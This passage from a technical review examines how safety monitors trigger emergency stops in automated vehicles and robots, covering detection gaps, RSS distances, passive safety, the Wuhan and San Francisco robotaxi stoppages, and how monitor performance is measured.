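These figures assume that the car does not brake before the alarm. Often, though, the car has already detected the obstacle and begun to slow down when its detector stops detecting it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) calculates how long such a gap in detection can last before it causes a crash.

In their example, a car travelling at 54 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle and plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², stopping 5 metres behind it. The driving controller keeps recalculating the deceleration it needs, *v*²/(2(*D* − 5)), where *D* is the distance to the vehicle in metres. If the detector misses the vehicle, the controller stops braking as if the road were clear and, in the worst case, accelerates again at 1 m/s². When the detection returns, the car has to brake harder than planned, up to its limit of 8 m/s². A single missed frame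 does no harm because slightly harder braking makes up for it, but a long gap uses up the road the car needs to stop.

| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst injury class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No crash | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 km/h | S0 (no injuries) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 28 km/h | S1 (light to moderate) |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 37 km/h | S2 (severe, survival probable) |
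| Over 3.57 s | 54 km/h | S3 (survival uncertain, or fatal) |

The injury classes apply to belted people in the front seats of the braking car, not to a pedestrian in its path. Each row assumes that the gap comes at the worst moment. For the shortest dangerous gap, that moment comes late. A rough calculation from the same equations shows that the car has by then slowed to about 9 km/h and is 8 metres from the other vehicle.

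One long gap is worse than several short ones with the same total length. In one of the paper's examples, two gaps totalling 4 seconds lead to the same impact speed, 6 m/s (22 km/h), as a single gap of 2.39 seconds. Treating all missed frames as consecutive therefore gives a cautious estimate of the danger.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima then compared the method with a real automated driving program in a detailed simulator. The program's tracker keeps an object in the description of the surroundings for nine frames after the detector loses it. With the parameters adjusted to this car, the calculation predicted that up to 7 missed frames were safe without the tracker and up to 16 with it. The researchers made the detector miss the stopped vehicle for 23 to 27 frames in a row, at the moment this would do the most harm, and ran each case 100 times. With 23 missed frames, the car never crashed. With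 24, it crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it crashed every time. The calculation was too cautious mainly because it assumed the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the gap, which it didn't.

A detector's average miss rate is a poor measure of its safety, because lengthening a detection gap by just four frames took the result from no crashes to a crash every time. Misses, like false alarms, can come in long runs. If each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, about 9% of gaps will last at least 24 frames. A monitor for missed detections has to raise its alarm while the gap is still short, and a three-frame persistence check uses up three of the frames the car can miss without crashing.

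### How far ahead can monitors warn?

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, an early attempt to predict a driving network's failures seconds in advance. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error to recognise unfamiliar camera images. In the tests, three lane-keeping networks drove around simulated tracks at up to 48 km/h, with intermittent darkness, rain, fog and snow.

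SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. At the threshold that achieved this, it raised false alarms in 4.6% of normal three-second windows in familiar weather, or roughly 55 an hour, although the paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. In changed weather, it raised false alarms in 11.9% of normal windows, and only 28% of alarms were followed by a failure. A stricter threshold reduced the false alarms in familiar weather to 0.2% of windows, but SelfOracle then predicted only 56% of the failures.

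The six-second figure is also doubtful as a measure of how early SelfOracle can predict a crash, because SelfOracle may have been detecting the fog instead. Stocco and Calzana caution that the figure may partly reflect their tracks, where conditions worsened gradually and the images looked unfamiliar long before the car failed.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested SelfOracle again in the same simulator, on 265 failures, and compared it with an ensemble of ten copies of the driving network, each trained from a different random start. The ensemble raises an alarm when the copies' steering commands disagree strongly. One second before a failure, the ensemble detected 100% of failures and SelfOracle 94%. Three seconds before, they detected 88% and 64%. At three seconds, about three quarters of the ensemble's alarms were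 correct, compared with about half of SelfOracle's. A car travelling at 48 km/h can stop in less than three seconds, even on a wet road. However, these networks only had to keep to a track, so the results don't show how early such a monitor would detect a conflict with other traffic.

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a monitor in simulated traffic, using Baidu's Apollo driving software and the CARLA simulator. The monitor reads the messages exchanged between perception, prediction, planning and control, and estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. They set its threshold to raise false alarms in about 5% of safe frames. When other cars cut in on a motorway, it detected all 25 crashes, with a median warning of 4.2 seconds. At an intersection, it detected 98 of 99, with a median of 2.8 seconds. By the stopping formula, both medians are enough to stop from 120 km/h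 on a dry road, but only the longer one is on a wet road.

The false alarms make these figures much less impressive. On the motorway, only 37% of the runs with an alarm ended in a crash, so the monitor also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 safe runs. The median warning of 4.2 seconds is also longer than the three seconds it was meant to predict, so at least half of the warnings began while the test still classed the situation as safe. Some of these may have been false alarms that happened to precede a crash. With a stricter threshold and an alarm only after three alarming frames in a row, the monitor raised false alarms in only 2 of 33 safe runs at the intersection, but it detected only 55 of the 99 crashes.

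Cheng and colleagues also tested simpler monitors at the intersection. One based on time to collision detected every crash, but only 1.1 seconds ahead. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time. This is the same distance as in the late alarm above, where the car still hits the obstacle at 29 km/h. A monitor modelled on SelfOracle warned 3.7 seconds ahead but missed 17 crashes.

Newer driving models often use a single large network to turn sensor data into a planned path. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses such a network's internal activity to compute a risk score for each road user, for the car's own plan and for each element of the road map. It then combines the scores so that one high value isn't lost in the average. With false alarms in at most 5% of frames,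 the monitor detected about half of the failures within the two seconds before they happened. These failures included red-light violations as well as collisions.

The monitor's average warning was 0.70 seconds, counting each missed failure as zero. For the failures it detected, this works out to about 1.4 seconds, just enough to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road. Even this may be optimistic, because Liang and colleagues chose the threshold for this comparison on the same test routes they used to measure the result.

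A monitor may not need access to the driving network's internals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors that predict large errors in a driving network's planned path. A monitor that used only the car's motion, its navigation command and the planned path ranked a randomly chosen bad plan as riskier than a good one 92% of the time. A monitor that read the network's internals did so 87% of the time, and combining the two gave no clear improvement. The study did not measure how early the warnings came.

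### The vehicle behind

A car that stops in time can still cause a crash if the vehicle behind it cannot. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the distances that road users must keep so that each can respond to danger. Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Protected*, give its minimum distance between two vehicles travelling in the same direction:

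*d*ₘᵢₙ = max(0, *v*₁ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂))

The rear vehicle travels at *v*₁ and the front one at *v*₂. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front vehicle suddenly brakes at its maximum, *b*₂. The rear driver or system takes time ρ to react, during which the rear vehicle may still accelerate at *a*. The rear vehicle then brakes at *b*₁, the minimum deceleration that RSS requires. The formula subtracts the front vehicle's stopping distance from the rear vehicle's.

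Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 120 km/h, one second apart, which is a gap of 33 metres. The driver behind takes one second to react and holds a steady speed until then. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the follower needs all 33 metres and stops just short of contact. But if the automated car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower manages only 6 m/s², the required gap is 33 + 93 − 69 = 57 metres, 23 metres more than the follower has. The follower hits the car in front about 3.7 seconds after that car began to brake, while travelling about 48 km/h faster. If the follower had still been accelerating at 2 m/s² during the reaction time, the required gap would have been 69 metres.

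The automated car could avoid this collision by limiting its own braking to 6 m/s², but it would then need 109 metres to stop instead of 86, and the alarm would have to come at least 3.3 seconds before impact instead of 2.6. Protecting the follower therefore requires about 0.7 seconds of extra warning. If the alarm comes less than 3.3 seconds before impact, the car must either hit the obstacle or risk a collision from behind.

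Under RSS, the follower is responsible for the gap, so the automated car may brake as hard as it can. Hoffmann and colleagues treat maximum braking as legally acceptable, assuming that everyone behind is keeping the required distance. If a driver follows too closely, the braking can still lead to a collision, even though that driver is at fault.

### When the brakes themselves may fail

RSS also assumes that the car's own brakes will keep working. Hoffmann and colleagues extend it to cases where the brakes are expected to fail, for example because they are overheating. A protection mechanism monitors the vehicle for early signs of failure and predicts how many seconds remain before the brakes stop working.

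If the front vehicle is already too close, the car checks whether it can stop at the usual deceleration before its brakes may fail. If it can't, it brakes harder, at a deceleration equal to its speed divided by the remaining time. For example, if the usual deceleration is 4 m/s², a stop from 120 km/h takes 8.3 seconds. If the brakes may fail in 6 seconds, the car has to brake at 5.6 m/s². If they may fail in 4 seconds, it would need 8.3 m/s². A car limited to 8 m/s² can't brake that hard, so it has to look for a way to steer clear.

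The extension also applies when there is no danger yet, because the vehicle in front could brake at any moment. The car calculates whether it could stop if that happened, allowing for its own reaction time and any speed it might gain during that time. At 120 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a possible acceleration of 2 m/s², it needs working brakes for about 4.8 seconds. Once the brakes are predicted to keep working for less time than that, the car starts to slow down.

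Constant maximum braking would be simpler, but Hoffmann and colleagues consider it too cautious because the predicted failure may come later than expected or not at all. They prove that their rules preserve the guarantees of RSS. The proof applies to the distances between vehicles that obey RSS, so it does not cover a driver following one second behind who needs 57 metres.

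## When is standing still safe, and when is it not?

An emergency stop is a good fallback only if the stopped system stays safe without the component that failed. Engineers call a set of states with this property a recovery set. Braking does not reach a recovery set if the machine needs the failed component to stand still, or if others cannot avoid the machine once it has stopped.

### From trains to drones

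Trains come closest to fully meeting this condition. A train cannot leave its track, and signalling keeps other trains out of the section a stopped train occupies. The main exception is a train on fire in a tunnel, where the passengers may be safer if it continues to the exit.

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor usually has mechanical brakes in its joints, so it stays in position even without power. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) describes a less simple case, commercial driverless vehicles that follow fixed routes through warehouses and port terminals and stop when a sensor detects something ahead. The stopping manoeuvre usually accounts for the vehicle's speed and braking but not for the object's movement, so collisions still happen.

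A car that stops in a city street depends on other drivers to avoid it, which is fairly easy for them. A driver travelling at 50 km/h who reacts within one second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 30 metres, and city drivers are used to delivery vans stopped in the lane.

In the middle lane of a motorway, the same driver at 120 km/h needs 126 metres to stop. If a lorry in front swerves around the stopped car and reveals it only 80 metres ahead, the driver will hit it at about 84 km/h unless there is room to swerve too. The danger also lasts as long as the car stands there. If 20 vehicles a minute use the lane, then in half an hour 600 drivers have to avoid the car or stop behind the queue it causes.

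A car that stops on a level crossing can't rely on an approaching train to avoid it. A train at 120 km/h whose emergency brakes slow it at 1 m/s² needs more than 550 metres to stop, eight times the braking distance of a car from the same speed on a dry road, and it can't swerve. A car whose perception becomes doubtful on the tracks should normally keep moving until it has cleared them, even if it has to drive the last few metres partly blind.

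A drone with several rotors can stand still in the air only while its motors, battery and position estimate all work. If the camera that provides this estimate fails, the drone may drift into a wall while trying to hover. Cutting the motors is worse, since a drone that falls from 30 metres hits the ground at up to 87 km/h. A fixed-wing aircraft can stop on a taxiway, but it can't hover, so it has to keep moving once it is in the air. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) gives braking as an example of an evasive manoeuvre for a car and circling as one for a plane.

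### Inevitable collision states

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) gave that name to situations in which a machine will eventually collide with something whatever it does, whether it brakes, steers or accelerates. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h with a large wall 2 metres ahead. At that speed, the vehicle would reach the wall in 0.07 seconds.

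Braking can also fail where another action would work. Fraichard's 2007 paper shows this with a robot moving along a line at speed *v* while an object approaches it at a constant speed *v*ᵦ. If the robot can brake and accelerate at up to *a*, it avoids the collision only if the gap is at least

*d* = (*v* + *v*ᵦ)²/(2*a*)

A vehicle that can't leave its line of travel can escape an oncoming object only by braking, stopping and then reversing until it is moving away as fast as the object is approaching. Suppose that a factory vehicle and a cart are travelling towards each other at 2 m/s each, and that the vehicle can brake and accelerate at 1 m/s². It needs 2 metres to stop but a gap of 8 metres to escape. If it starts to brake with exactly 8 metres left and then stays stopped, the cart hits it one second after it stops. If the gap is already smaller than 8 metres when it starts to brake, the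 vehicle is in an inevitable collision state.

A robot can rule out inevitable collision states completely only if it knows how everything around it will move, indefinitely far ahead. A cautious robot without this knowledge can treat each person as a disc whose radius grows at the person's top speed. Someone who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 15 metres after five seconds. The discs eventually cover all the ground, and then no path counts as safe.

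### What passive safety leaves to others

Bouraine and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker guarantee, called passive safety, that the robot will already be at rest if a collision happens. The robot then has to look ahead only until it would come to a stop. Their navigation program, PASSAVOID, keeps the robot out of every state in which it would hit something before it could stop, however it braked. The program needs only an upper limit on how fast other objects can move. It treats every point at the edge of the robot's view as a possible moving object, in case someone comes round a corner. Bouraine and colleagues prove that the program keeps the robot passively safe and demonstrate it in simulation.

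In an article for ERCIM News, Fraichard points out that no collisions would happen if everything that moves were passively safe, because two objects at rest can't collide. But a train approaching a level crossing is not passively safe, and neither is a driver looking at a phone.

The guarantee of passive safety, like the Simplex proofs, assumes that perception is correct. A car that brakes because its cameras have become unreliable has lost the information needed to prove that it will stop in time.

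In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) criticise passive safety for allowing a robot to stop where others can't avoid it. For example, a car that stops on a level crossing just before a train arrives is passively safe. They prefer "passive friendly" safety, which also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid a collision, given how well they can brake. By this standard, a car may stop on a 120 km/h road only where approaching drivers have about 126 metres to react and brake.

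Mitsch and colleagues use a proof-checking program to show that suitable controllers have these properties. They also define a version for robots with a limited view, in which the robot is responsible for collisions at its front and sides, and others are responsible for hitting it from behind. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety divides blame between a braking car and the car behind it in much the same way.

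Robots that move among people may have few collisions partly because the people avoid them. Fraichard's 2007 paper discusses guide robots that moved through crowded museums without noticeable collision problems, although some of their software treated walking visitors as stationary. Fraichard suspects that the robots avoided collisions only because visitors kept out of the way, and that the robots could have hit blind people. Fraichard calls this conjecture provocative, but it is a good reason not to treat a clean record among attentive people as proof that a robot's stopping rule is safe.

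### Stopping a humanoid robot

A factory arm can lose power in an emergency without much risk, but a humanoid robot would fall over. Its feet can push against the floor but can't grip it, so the robot stays upright only because the motors in its joints keep correcting its balance. Without power, the joints give way, and the robot may hit people or equipment as it falls.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the power cut with a fall-back controller that keeps the robot balanced and moves it into a standing pose, with both feet on the floor and the arms raised alongside the body. This pose is the robot's minimal risk condition, the stable state a machine should reach when it can't continue its task. The robot still needs its motors, balance sensors and computer to hold the pose, so the stop doesn't help if one of these has failed.

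The stop can also go wrong on the way. The fall-back controller takes no account of the surroundings, so a robot that is reaching over a conveyor may strike it while moving its arms into position. For every state *x* in which a stop might begin, Sun and colleagues define

*V*(*x*) = the probability that the robot reaches the standing pose within a time limit, without falling, colliding or exceeding the limits of its joints

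The "safe-stoppable envelope" is the set of states in which *V*(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, a stop from any state in the envelope should succeed at least 95% of the time.

Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a robot with 29 movable joints, and failed stops would damage a real robot, so the study's method, PRISM, trains a neural network to estimate *V* from simulated stops. The simulator places the robot in a state that occurs during its normal work, starts the fall-back controller and records a success or a failure. If 7 out of 10 very similar states lead to a successful stop, the network's best prediction for them is 0.7.

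Most states in normal operation are easy to stop from and add little to the network's training. PRISM therefore starts with three runs of the task, adds three more in each round, and takes many samples from the parts of a run where the current monitor makes large errors and few from the rest.

The simulated robot, a Unitree G1, had to pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it away and put it down. After 54 runs and 7,339 simulated stops, the monitor recognised 88% of the states from which a stop would fail and 94% of those from which it would succeed. A monitor trained on about as many evenly spaced samples from 30 runs recognised 78% of the states where a stop would fail and 96% of those where it would succeed.

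This comparison favours PRISM, which used data from 24 more runs. With data from only 30 runs, it identified 74% of the failing states, fewer than the other method, although it used 40% fewer samples. Evenly spaced samples from all 54 runs gave 89% but required 12,564 simulated stops. The results therefore show that PRISM saves simulation time, but not that it produces a better monitor.

The predicted risk was low while the robot walked and rose when it picked up or put down the object. Most failed stops were collisions of the upper body while the legs stood still, so the experiment provides less evidence about falls. One test did involve tripping, on a simulated floor with more grip than usual. Although better grip shortens a car's emergency stop, it can make a walking robot's stop fail, because the feet no longer slip slightly as the robot slows down and it tips over them. The monitor detected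 only 75% of the failing states on this floor, compared with 89% on the normal one.

Sun and colleagues also varied the monitor's threshold in simulation:

| Failing states recognised | Safe states wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 99% | 38% |
| 96% | 12% |
| 94% | 6% |
| 82% | 1% |

They argue that a rate above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, a reliability level for industrial safety equipment. This claim goes too far because SIL 2 applies to the whole safety function, including the sensors, the computer and the fall-back controller, whereas the 99% covers only the monitor's classifications in a simulator. The monitor also reached that rate only at a setting that wrongly flagged more than a third of the safe states.

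For the real-world test, the researchers recorded a physical G1 as it did the task among virtual objects. On five runs not used in training, the monitor recognised 94% of the failing states and 70% of the safe ones. The researchers used the simulator to determine which stops would fail, starting from the recorded states. The test shows that the monitor can process data from a real robot, but its predictions have not been checked against stops on a real floor.

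The monitor has also not yet triggered any stops by itself. Sun and colleagues want it to start the fall-back controller before the robot leaves the envelope. Once the robot is outside, stopping would be the wrong response to an alarm, because the alarm means that the stop will probably fail. For such cases, they suggest a separate controller that first brings the robot back to a state from which it can stop.

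### The robotaxis in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped on roads across Wuhan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, police said more than 100 cars had stopped and that a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system malfunction". Some cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, an elevated road built for fast traffic, while other vehicles passed on both sides.

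The doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some people spent nearly two hours in the cars. The police reported no injuries, but Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions online videos of vehicles running into the back of stopped taxis. A taxi hit this way still counts as passively safe in the technical sense, because it was at rest when the crash happened.

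Baidu suspended the service the next day and restarted part of it in outlying districts in August. In September, it had still not published the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspect that a fault in the cloud connection or the software triggered a "safe stop" function. A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the loss of the cloud connection was the cause but gives no source.

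If the commentary is right, the cars may have stopped while their own cameras, computers and brakes were working normally. A car in that condition could have left the ring road before stopping. But neither Baidu nor the police have shown that a safety monitor raised an alarm, so the case is evidence about the danger of standing still, not about how well monitors work.

### The blackout in San Francisco

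The cause of the stoppages in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is much clearer. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, though, a car sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer.

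Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable problems for several hours after the first lights failed around noon. At about 5 p.m., by its account, requests rose far above the usual level and the answers came late, so some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Fortune (2025) describes cars that had stopped in the middle of intersections, so that other drivers had to swerve around them.

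Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and employees had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic. Its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, so they could usually handle the situation.

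The cars were following a cautious rule from the company's early days, when its fleet was small. Waiting at an intersection for a few seconds is harmless, but the rule set no limit on the wait. The filing doesn't mention an alarm from a safety monitor or emergency braking.

### Blocked emergency crews

At 5:46 p.m. on the day of the blackout, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reproduces the message, one of five in three hours. In its filing, Waymo says it knows of two cars that emergency crews had to move by hand, but declines to speculate about the crews' wider experience.

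The effect may have been more serious than these two cases suggest. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли* reports second-hand, from the magazine Fast Company's review of city documents, that one robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and another held up the fire crew for several minutes on its way to the burning substation.

Passive safety does not cover this kind of harm. A fire engine can brake in time to avoid the stopped car, but people may still die because it arrives late. The harm from a stop therefore also depends on how long the car blocks the road and who needs to get past.

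In a July 2026 letter to all developers of driverless cars, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to signs such as flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, told developers to focus their resources on fixing it immediately and said it would meet with them by the end of the month.

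The letter names no company, gives no technical causes and doesn't mention safety monitors. A car that drives into a fire scene also has a different problem from one that stops and stays put. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency service leaders had told regulators that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding". Their complaints included cars that froze on active roads.

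### Why a whole fleet stops at once

Suppose each of 100 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down in any hour. If the breakdowns are independent, one car stops about every ten hours, and a recovery crew can collect it. If the cars stop only when a server they all depend on fails, all 100 stop together about once every 1,000 hours. Each car stops equally often in both cases, but only the simultaneous stops block a city.

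A fault inside a single car is usually of the first type. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites contractors of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, who said its software sometimes shut down and caused a sudden stop. Cars in a fleet share many things, including software, maps, a cloud connection, remote staff and surroundings. If a dark traffic light or low sun confuses one car, it will probably confuse others nearby, because they all run the same neural networks.

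When cars must wait for remote staff to help them, many small delays can add up to a standstill. Suppose that 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and that each request takes an employee 30 seconds. Ten employees can answer 1,200 requests an hour, three times as many as they receive. If a blackout makes each car need help after every five minutes of driving, the ten employees can still release only 20 cars a minute, so they need 40 minutes to release all 800. Each car then drives for five minutes and waits for about 35, so about 700 cars are standing at any moment.

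Stopped cars can also trap each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that some robotaxis blocked others during the blackout. Staff may have to move particular cars first to clear the road, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Crowds can cause similar jams without a power cut. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed.

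Since the blackout, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for help less often. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency, calls for a federal requirement that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

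More remote staff would have helped in San Francisco, but they can't reach a car that has lost its connection. A mandatory Chinese safety standard, whose drafters finished the text in June 2026, requires a car to handle the situation with its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to the 凤凰网 commentary.

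## How well does monitor-triggered braking work in tests?

A monitor that brakes should prevent crashes without braking unnecessarily. A test has to measure both, because a monitor that never let the car move would also prevent crashes. In simulations, such monitors prevent anywhere from about half of crashes to all of them. Much of this variation comes from how researchers chose the test cases and which crashes they counted.

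### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for any monitor of a perception system. It gives each test case a safety score *S*, which is low if someone gets hurt, and a mission score *M*, which is low if the vehicle makes little progress. Both scores cover everything that happens after the perception system's output, so a missed pedestrian lowers *S* even if the collision comes seconds later.

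The measures compare the system without a monitor (subscript 0), with the monitor (m) and with perfect perception (p), averaged over *n* test cases:

Safety gain = (1/*n*) Σ (*S*ₘ − *S*₀)

Residual hazard = (1/*n*) Σ (*S*ₚ − *S*ₘ)

Availability cost = (1/*n*) Σ (*M*₀ − *M*ₘ)

Suppose that *S* is 1 for a trip without a crash and 0 for a trip with one, and that *M* is the share of the trip the car completes. If the car crashes in 10 of 100 trips without the monitor and in 4 of 100 with it, the monitor raises the average *S* from 0.90 to 0.96. The safety gain is that increase of 0.06, and the residual hazard is the 0.04 by which the average still falls short of 1. If the monitor also stops the car halfway through 20 trips the car would otherwise have completed, those stops lower the average *M* by 0.10, which is the availability cost.

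The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, here 0.10. As long as the monitor causes no crashes, the safety gain divided by the unmonitored hazard is the coverage, here 60%. The safety gain is negative if the monitor adds more hazard than it removes.

### One alarm can end the trip

Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to a CARLA simulator scene where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in the camera image, and brakes when a detected pedestrian overlaps a fixed danger zone ahead.

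The monitor adds two checks. A contrast check raises an alarm when the image has too little contrast, as it might in fog or with a blurred lens. A plausibility check compares successive frames and raises an alarm when, for example, a bounding box suddenly appears in front of the car. Any alarm brings the car to a halt between one frame and the next and ends the drive.

The researchers ran the scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, with twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare, rain and missing blocks of pixels. They scored the monitor on whether it flagged the frames in which the detector was wrong, and separately on whether the car hit the pedestrian and how long it kept driving.

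| Scored on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor seems good at catching the detector's errors. The detector was wrong in 24.7% of frames, the monitor flagged three quarters of these, and false alarms affected only 6.5% of all frames. The monitor prevented half of the crashes but reduced availability by 80%.

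The two availability figures differ so much because a single alarm ends the drive. False alarms in 6.5% of frames amount to about 14 frames in an average run, and the car loses every frame after the first false alarm. An alarm about a harmless error also stops the car permanently, although the first scoring method counts such an alarm as a success.

The two safety figures differ because a crash depends on a few frames. A monitor can flag most of the detector's errors and still miss the ones just before the pedestrian reaches the lane. If the detector never finds her and the contrast is normal, neither check raises an alarm.

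The 80% probably overstates the downside in ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately damaged the images and the car could not restart after an alarm. The safety result is probably too favourable, since a real car at 50 km/h needs about 19 metres to stop. The figures also correspond to only 8 crashes in 53 runs, of which the monitor prevented 4, so the true share of crashes prevented could plausibly be anywhere between 16% and 84%.

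A similar trade-off appears with real photographs. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied the three measures to a large collection of road images in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. Their monitors use conditions such as weather, brightness and contrast to predict whether an object detector will make a mistake. In one test, they counted only mistakes that could cause a crash with a stopped car ahead, which occurred in about one image in 200.

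A neural network used as the monitor caught about 85% of the dangerous mistakes but raised false alarms in 77% of all images. A decision tree caught fewer of the mistakes than a monitor that guessed at random, and raised almost as many false alarms. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor, which uses rules that people can read, raised false alarms in only 3% of images but caught none of the dangerous mistakes.

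They argue that little hazard was left to remove because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector performs badly. This may be true, but the monitor's false alarms, though few, came with no gain in safety in this test. The test involved no driving, so lost availability was measured in rejected images. If each rejection had stopped a car, availability would have fallen much further, as it did in the pedestrian experiment.

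### When a false alarm is itself a hazard

In the pedestrian experiment, the only harm from a false alarm is lost driving time. But a false alarm can reduce safety in Guerin and colleagues' other example, where a drone has to land in a city after losing track of its position.

The drone photographs the ground, and a neural network labels each pixel of a lower-resolution copy as road, building, tree and so on. The software then looks for circular landing sites without roads or buildings and chooses the least hazardous one. A monitor examines each site again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds any road or building. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

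The researchers tested the monitor on 420 images, made up of 70 aerial photographs and copies altered with fog, blur and other faults. It performed well when judged site by site, with a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. They then scored the place where the drone would come down, giving zero for any area with a road or building and more points for safer ground. On this measure, the safety gain fell to 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard.

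The site-by-site scoring does not count false alarms, but rejecting a good site can leave the drone with only its parachute, which may carry it onto a road. The safety gain was negative for some images. A car faces the same problem if a false alarm makes it stop on a level crossing. Counting only missed detections is therefore enough only if the fall-back is safe wherever it begins.

### Test cases that resemble the training cases

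Zhang, Huang and Li report much better results in *SALUS* (2022) for a monitor that brakes when it predicts a crash. They used a simulator to build it for three versions of Baidu's Apollo driving software. For each version, a search program spent ten hours varying the speeds and lane changes of nearby cars, favouring changes that brought Apollo closer to a crash that would be its fault. The searches found 9 to 14 such crashes per version.

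To get enough training data, the researchers sorted these crashes into groups and made hundreds of variants by raising or lowering the other cars' speeds by 10%. They then trained a neural network to recognise the movements that lead to each group of crashes. Every quarter of a second, the network uses the distance between the cars, their speeds and their steering over the previous 1.25 seconds to estimate the danger for the next two seconds. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the monitor takes control and brakes until the danger has passed.

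The table shows how often Apollo crashed in the test runs, without a monitor and with each of the three monitors.

| Monitor | Apollo 3.5 | Apollo 5.0 | Apollo 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 50.7% | 27.6% |
| Built for 3.5 | 1.75% | 6.24% | 7.18% |
| Built for 5.0 | 0% | 0% | 5.55% |
| Built for 6.0 | 0.75% | 0.60% | 0.25% |

Each monitor prevented at least 97.2% of the crashes on the version it was built for. However, the researchers made the test cases the same way as the training cases, with the same 10% speed changes to the same kinds of crash. A monitor that had only memorised a dozen crashes might also recognise such close variants, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would brake before a crash unlike any the ten-hour search had found.

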